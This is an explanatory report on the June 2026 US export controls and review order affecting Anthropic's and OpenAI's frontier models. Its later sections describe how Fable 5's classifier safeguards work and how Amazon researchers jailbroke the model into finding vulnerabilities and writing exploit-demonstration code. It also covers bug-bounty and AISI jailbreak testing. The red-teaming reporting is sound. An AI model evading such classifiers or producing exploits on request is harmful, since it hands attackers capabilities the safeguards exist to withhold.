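# US government controls on the release of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frontier AI models, June 2026

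## The models, the agencies and US policy before June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted the newest AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June OpenAI said that it had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. About 20 approved organisations got them first. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, Reuters reported that day. The same day CIA director John Ratcliffe called the capabilities of such models "akin to digital nuclear weapons", which the press read as a defence of the restrictions.

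### Mythos Preview and the worry about software flaws

All of these are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, answer a medical question or write a computer program, and the programming ability alarmed officials. A model that writes programs well is also good at finding mistakes in them. Some mistakes are vulnerabilities, security flaws that let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. Code that does this is called an exploit. Programmers who can find vulnerabilities can repair them, but criminals can use the same skill to find them first and break in.

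On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why. Over a few weeks the model had found thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which much other software uses to handle video; automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Mythos Preview also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete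 control of the machine. The maintainers of all three have patched these flaws.

Until recently, only a few people had the expertise to do this kind of work, which provided some protection. A model that anyone can pay to use removes that protection.

So Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Through Project Glasswing it went to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic put up as much as $100 million in usage credits. By the start of June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the hard part was no longer finding them but checking, reporting and patching them all. On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water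 and healthcare, from more than 15 countries. The foreign members matter for what followed, because an export control can reach them. (In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a broader scheme for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program.)

Anthropic thought that many other AI companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quoted Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, who warned that China might be closer to its own equivalent of Mythos than many US policymakers hoped.

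### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public for the first time (Nolan, 2026). The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Anthropic released the same underlying model with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5, but only to a small number of Glasswing partners for use in cyber defence.

Many of those safeguards are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they work. The classifiers block a request for a chain of exploits because it is plainly harmful. They also block requests to look for security holes in code, where the purpose is unclear because a defender and an attacker might use the same words. Anthropic also set them to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this extra band the safety margin, and made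 it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that the false alarms would frustrate users.

The margin exists partly because of jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A user who fools the classifiers slightly should end up in the band of probably harmless requests and get no further. More serious jailbreaks can unlock one harmful behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or a whole class of them (a universal jailbreak). Anthropic said at the launch that making any model fully jailbreak-proof was probably impossible.

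These safeguards were also very new. On 2 June, one week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may have finished the work in the final days. Still, an official comparing the two announcements had some reason to wonder how much testing Anthropic had done between them.

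### Exports, licences and the agencies

The government used trade law against the two models. Exporting means sending goods, software or technical information out of the country, as when a factory in Ohio ships a lathe to a customer in Brazil or emails the customer the drawings. Most exports need no permission, but some need a licence, which is a government permit for a particular transaction or set of transactions. For example, a US firm that wants to sell advanced chip-making machines to a plant in China has to apply for a licence, and the government can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

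In a deemed export, nothing crosses a border. Suppose the Ohio factory employs an engineer from India on a work visa and shows her the drawings for a high-precision machine whose technology is controlled. The law treats this as an export to India, and the factory needs whatever licence it would have needed to send the drawings there. The rule does not cover green-card holders. The idea that an export can happen inside the United States helps explain the June order, which applied to foreign nationals in the country as well as abroad. It even covered Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, as The Hacker News reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

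The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system for civilian technology, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. It keeps the list of controlled items, decides on licence applications and pursues violators. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS can also tell a single company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Until 12 June, no export restriction applied to Anthropic's two models.

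The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The executive order of 2 June on voluntary review before release also gave it the job of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Neither the NSA nor CAISI issues export licences.

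The other two are White House offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and technology. Anthropic said it had worked with both, among other offices, over the ten weeks to 30 June while the government developed the approach in the executive order.

### The hands-off policy

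That order departed from earlier policy. On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced AI models. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the reasoning. In Klare's summary, the White House saw AI as a race, mainly against China, and thought American companies would win if the government did not interfere.

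The same thinking extended to export controls. In its last days, the Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other adversaries could get practically none. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, as Just Security recalled a year later.

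The discarded rule covered copies of a model leaving the country. It would still have let a user in Paris send questions to a model on an American server, which the June 2026 order prevented for two models. In that respect, the administration restricted those two models more than the rule it had scrapped as too burdensome would have restricted any model.

Klare attributed the administration's change of mind to evidence that advanced models sometimes got around the limits their makers set, to the hacking skills of Mythos, and to a dispute with Anthropic over how far a private company may decide what the military does with its AI. The dispute also led to a memorandum on AI in national security, which Trump signed four days after the executive order. Under the memorandum, suppliers need the government's prior approval to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on, as Constantin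 (2026) noted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system rather than a person decides to kill. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on surveillance and autonomous warfare.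 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

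In 2010 Congress created one of the powers that Hegseth used against Anthropic, to deal with the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system or plant something in it. He was responding to a contract term that the company had stated openly. The Pentagon argued in a four-page memorandum that a hostile supplier might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Lin found no sign that Anthropic could do this, because the undisputed evidence was that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it running.

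The government also did not consistently act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day the formal letter reached Anthropic, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The NSA and NASA began using Mythos in April, according to press reports in the court record.

This history led some observers to suspect in June that the export order was another move against Anthropic, Just Security reported. The suspicion was reasonable, given how Hegseth and Trump had talked about the company. But other parts of the government had been working closely with Anthropic for two months by then, and OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, also faced a restriction two weeks later. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to examine the motives for the June order closely, but it doesn't establish what they were.

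Courts have struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and upheld the other. Because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law (10 U.S.C. 3252). She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no hearing beforehand and had gone beyond the statute. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's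 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling on the first designation remains in effect.

The surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Constantin reported that by September the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive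 in three major cases since 2018.

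## The executive order of 2 June: voluntary review before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own computers. Agencies had to strengthen the defences of military and civilian networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists and give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into systems. Section 3 invites developers to show the government their most capable new AI models early, and lawyers and politicians have argued ever since about whether a developer can really decline.

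### The steps in section 3

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to design a review process. The departments were the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps defend civilian networks).

The process starts with classified tests of how good a model is at hacking. A model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Only cyber capability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the definition.

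The order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", and the agencies share test results with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out that a developer would therefore have little basis for contesting a designation. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so if the threshold is secret, researchers won't know whether the model they are training exceeds it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, thought it fine to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise game them, but saw little gain in hiding the results. That seems right, because the agencies could disclose the threshold and the results without revealing the questions.

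David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI and crypto czar until March and still advises him, wrote on the day of the signing that the order would apply only to big steps up in cyber capability, such as Mythos. He said routine upgrades, such as the one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, would not count. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quoted his post. The order's text contains no such limit. The NSA could build one into the threshold, but outsiders could not check whether it had.

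Once the tests exist, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure, much as Glasswing's members did with Mythos Preview. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that the government has no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, or for giving its views on partners. The whole procedure could therefore take much longer than 30 days.

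In the order, the 30 days run before the developer's planned release "to other trusted partners". Many summaries, including Fortune (2026), Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, wrongly described them as the period before public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks and software firms on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 December, the government's access could begin on 1 September, three months before the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the gap could be longer or shorter.

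The difference also affects who can test the model. If the government has the model to itself for a month, other testers may have to wait. Mowshowitz worried that these could include the UK's AI Security Institute, the evaluation group METR, and the security teams at Google and Microsoft.

The order also has no procedure for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Officials can examine such a model for 30 days, but section 3 gives them no power to delay its release or demand changes. Mitchell (2026) reported on 20 May in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the draft postponed this question, and the signed version did too.

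### The two clauses that left room for the 12 June letter

Section 3(c) is the administration's main evidence that the review is voluntary. It bars anyone from reading section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Sacks wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime.

That overstates the effect of section 3(c), which is only a rule for interpreting section 3. An official can't use section 3 to require a company to get a licence, but may already have that power under a law passed by Congress, which section 3(c) doesn't affect. Section 5(a)(i) expressly preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". Executive orders routinely contain that provision, and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order. However, Trump could have instructed the Commerce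 Department not to use its existing licensing powers on AI models, and he didn't.

Export control is one of those existing powers. The letter of 12 June imposed a licence requirement on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which looks much like what section 3(c) disclaims, but the Commerce Department didn't rely on section 3. Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had most likely used export control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act, though whether the Act authorises the requirement is a separate question.

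Before the letter went out, lawyers at Wilson Sonsini wrote that the disclaimer "does not speak to export controls", and that a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. If the lawyers were right, a developer that volunteered a model for testing might be helping the government decide what to control.

Nor could Anthropic have taken section 3(c) to court. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

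### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would divide up the work of scanning software with AI, since companies working separately may report the same flaw twice while other programs go unscanned. It would also confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Checking and patching flaws had already become the hard part for Glasswing's members.

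Joining is voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned companies that a court might later order them to hand over vulnerability data they had shared. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information offers some protection, but members would have to check that it covers what they share.

The choice of the Treasury puzzled people because CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) usually do this work. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributed the choice to worry about the banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's lead role in dealing with AI companies after Mythos appeared.

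### How the text arose

Officials had considered something much stricter. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for new medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who would test the models, a job that Commerce's testing unit, CAISI, was already doing.

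The resulting draft order made review voluntary and gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Companies began to receive details on the evening of Tuesday 19 May, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China.

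Sacks reportedly played a large part in this. He had attended briefings that week and indicated that he wouldn't oppose the order. Then he called Trump and argued that a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice and slow the companies down, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The Washington Post reported that calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also helped to change Trump's mind. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Zuckerberg's company, Meta, both denied this and said the conversations took place after Trump had decided. One person told Axios, for *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), that Trump "just hates regulation". Most of this comes from anonymous sources with grudges, but several outlets reported the same argument from Sacks, and the reason Trump gave in public is similar to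 part of that argument.

Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, worked to revive the order, WIRED reported, and it was back within two weeks. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told the administration that it couldn't put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. At a White House meeting on Monday 1 June, with Sacks on the phone, Trump's aides settled on 30 days. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day.

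The draft order leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces it in full. The final version is nearly identical. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable changes, both in section 3.

The first is the cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026) reports that Sacks used the phrase because companies could comply with the new limit without delaying their releases. The cut matters because less than three months can pass between one model and the next.

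The second change gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal part in the review. The draft required the three departments to consult the director of NIST, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, while the signed order required them to consult the Commerce Secretary "through" that director. This gave Lutnick no new power over exports, which his department already controlled, but it meant that the official who wrote to Anthropic on 12 June was also one of the order's named advisers on the voluntary process.

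Some accounts credit Sacks with more. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that he had secured a voluntary framework, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. Both provisions were already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, and the wording of section 3(c) didn't change. Sacks may well have won them earlier, but they weren't concessions made to get Trump's signature in June. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance now at the lobbying firm BGR Group, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

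### Whether developers could refuse

As written, the order is very mild for a government review of AI models. A developer decides whether to ask if its model is covered and whether to hand it over, and faces no penalty for staying out. Frazier and Rozenshtein defended even the 90-day version as modest, and argued that the alternative was worse because officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so CSIS doubted that the order would change much of what they did. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the May draft. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

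The argument that the order pressures companies to take part rests on what the government can do to them outside it. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advised developers that staying out might hurt their chances of winning federal contracts or becoming trusted partners. Ropes & Gray added that once most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, the companies that stay out start to look careless. The White House had also stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies before the order existed, without any formal process, according to press reports that Kahn cited. Mowshowitz called the order a licensing requirement in effect, and predicted that every leading developer would take part.

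On 2 June this was partly a guess about how officials would behave. The export order made it much more concrete, and HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) warned that the threat of sudden export controls now made it risky to stay out of the review. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, came close to confirming this. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the order, S&P Global (2026) reported. His agency issues export licences, so developers had good reason to take the remark seriously. It is the best evidence that the review, though voluntary on paper, had become close to compulsory.

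Still, taking part didn't guarantee good treatment. HSF Kramer noted that Anthropic got the letter even though it had shown the government its new model before the June release and worked with officials on the risks.

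## The security report that led to the order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m. on Friday. Amazon shared its report with Anthropic and the government but not with the public, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic, an expert Anthropic consulted, and anonymous officials.

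### How Fable 5's safeguards worked

The two models have the same weights, so Fable 5 could in principle do anything Mythos 5 could. Only the safeguards kept its full hacking ability from the public. The most important were the safety classifiers, which worked in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the models. A probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal calculations, screened all traffic. Anything it flagged went to a separate language model, which assessed the conversation and the probe's result to determine whether to block it.

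To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected conversations that broke its rules on hacking and added variations resembling the jailbreaks that worried it most. Automated attackers then looked for ways past the classifiers, and Anthropic added their attacks to the training data. It gave extra weight to tasks that a model carries out by itself over many steps, because it thought these made widespread abuse possible.

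In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and the app notified the user. Companies that connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had chosen the same fallback. So someone who asked Fable 5 for help with hacking should have got roughly what Opus 4.8, which was already public, would have given them.

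That is much less than Mythos 5 can do. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and awards up to 16 points per flaw for progress towards taking over the program. On average, Mythos 5 scored 10.75 points, Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.44. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at this test, after an average of 27 turns.

Nobody tried to fool the safeguards in the cyber evaluations that Anthropic described in its launch post, but other tests covered such attempts. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways past the safeguards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards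 a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic disclosed this on launch day, two days before Jassy raised the alarm about what seems to have been a narrower problem.

The wide safety margin let Anthropic release the model sooner, according to the launch post. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those sessions were harmless.

After the models came back in July, Anthropic published a list of what it wants the classifiers to block. They should always block plainly criminal work, such as writing ransomware. Until Anthropic can better check who is asking, they should also block exploit development, which security professionals do legitimately. They should also block searches for flaws that other widely available models couldn't find. Anthropic considers easier searches low-risk, though the classifiers still block many of them as part of the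 safety margin. It considers fixing simple or already known flaws harmless.

By this standard, a bypass is serious if it gets Fable 5 to write exploits or to find flaws that other public models miss. But Anthropic published the list after its dispute with the government, so it may have written some of the criteria with Amazon's report in mind.

### How the finding reached the Treasury Secretary

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, GeekWire reported. It also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. Amazon stood to lose if Fable 5 went offline, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic.

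It is less clear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cited an unnamed source in Politico who claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

The fullest account of what happened next is in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which relied for this part on two people familiar with Amazon. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to him the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.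 If that is right, Jassy raised a general concern as well as a fault in one product, but the order that followed applied only to Anthropic.

At least five other companies contacted senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, in addition to Jassy's call, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios didn't name the companies or say what they reported, so they may have found problems of their own or just passed on what Amazon had found.

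The White House asked the NSA to help review the finding. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reports that the NSA believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, and that this prompted the administration to act. If the agency meant all of the guardrails, it had found a much worse problem than Anthropic has described. But the article doesn't say what the NSA tested, and the agency had about a day at most between Jassy's call and the government's demand that Anthropic withdraw the models.

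The NSA had also been pushing for emergency export controls before Amazon found anything, and even before Fable 5 came out, according to Herrera and Nolan's summary of reporting by The Washington Post. The dispute was over who had access to Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets named it as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The White House first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks before the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut the company off without any such threat.

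*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one person who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did warn in his letter that military intelligence users in China or Russia might get hold of the models, according to Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy.

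Amazon's report probably triggered the order without being the only reason for it. The government also restricted Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cyber safeguards and went only to approved partners. Worries about who those partners were explain that restriction better than a hole in Fable 5's safeguards does.

### The calls on Friday 12 June

Officials and Anthropic agree that they spoke on Friday, that Anthropic played down the finding, and that the letter came in the late afternoon, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They disagree about how the conversation went.

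An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and wouldn't say what the threat was. The next day, White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that this was "not a real issue". The Anthropic source denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

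The two accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic said in its statement that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter contained no details of the security concern. It also said it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company therefore had a good idea of what Amazon had found, even if no official had explained why it threatened national security. It is also possible that Amodei refused to pull the models within 90 minutes but was willing to change the safeguards. Neither side's account settles the important question of whether officials offered to leave the models up while Anthropic worked on a fix.

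Anthropic also says that the government had approved Fable 5's release. A person close to the company told Freifeld that Anthropic had tested the model with the government beforehand and received approval to deploy it. Anthropic's side had earlier said only that the company notified the government several times and the government didn't object. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. That complaint is weak because the order's review was voluntary and the agencies had until August to design it.

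One official also said that Anthropic knew someone might jailbreak Fable 5 and released it anyway. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged this risk on 9 June. If the risk was a reason to keep the model off the market, it was one before Amazon's researchers started work.

### What the researchers got out of the model

Anthropic gave its fullest description of the report on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The 12 June statement had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", not the exploit code. The omission was significant because exploit development is among the things Anthropic says the classifiers should block.

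Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. It named eight: its own Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

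Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the output in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its post doesn't give the number of attempts each model needed. The tests also covered only the flaws in the report. Weak and strong models can both find easy flaws, so only tests on harder ones would show whether the bypass gave access to Fable 5's extra ability. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" may be true of the report, but the tests don't show what the technique would have produced on more difficult code.

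Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to help at first, but the researchers got around the refusal. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing patches. These scripts may be what Anthropic called an exploit demonstration, since one way to test a patch is to try the attack it should prevent.

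Moussouris thought the model had done ordinary defensive work and that the order was misguided. She also argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic later trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding more often.

Anthropic chose Moussouris, which is a reason for some caution, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Axios reported that the administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", but that has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. Andrew Morris of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence reached a similar view. According to GeekWire, he told The Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had found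 bugs in at least four programs but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that GPT-5.5, Kimi and Anthropic's older models could review code for flaws in a similar way, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about the other models than about Amazon's finding. Kahn also raised the concern that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. But he noted that the bypass hadn't unlocked Mythos's most potent ability, which is combining several flaws into an attack without human help.

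Amazon has said little about how bad the problem was. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, by its security chief Amy Herzog, says the guardrails' most important purpose is to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". Herzog wrote that Amazon's testers had helped Anthropic improve the safeguards and that the new version gives adversaries no significant new capabilities. She didn't say whether the old version had given them any, or whether Amazon agreed with Anthropic's comparison tests.

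Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, examined both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, experts in the department that issued the order thought well of the safeguards it was worried about. But strong safeguards can still have a flaw, and Anthropic doesn't report what CAISI thought of the bypass.

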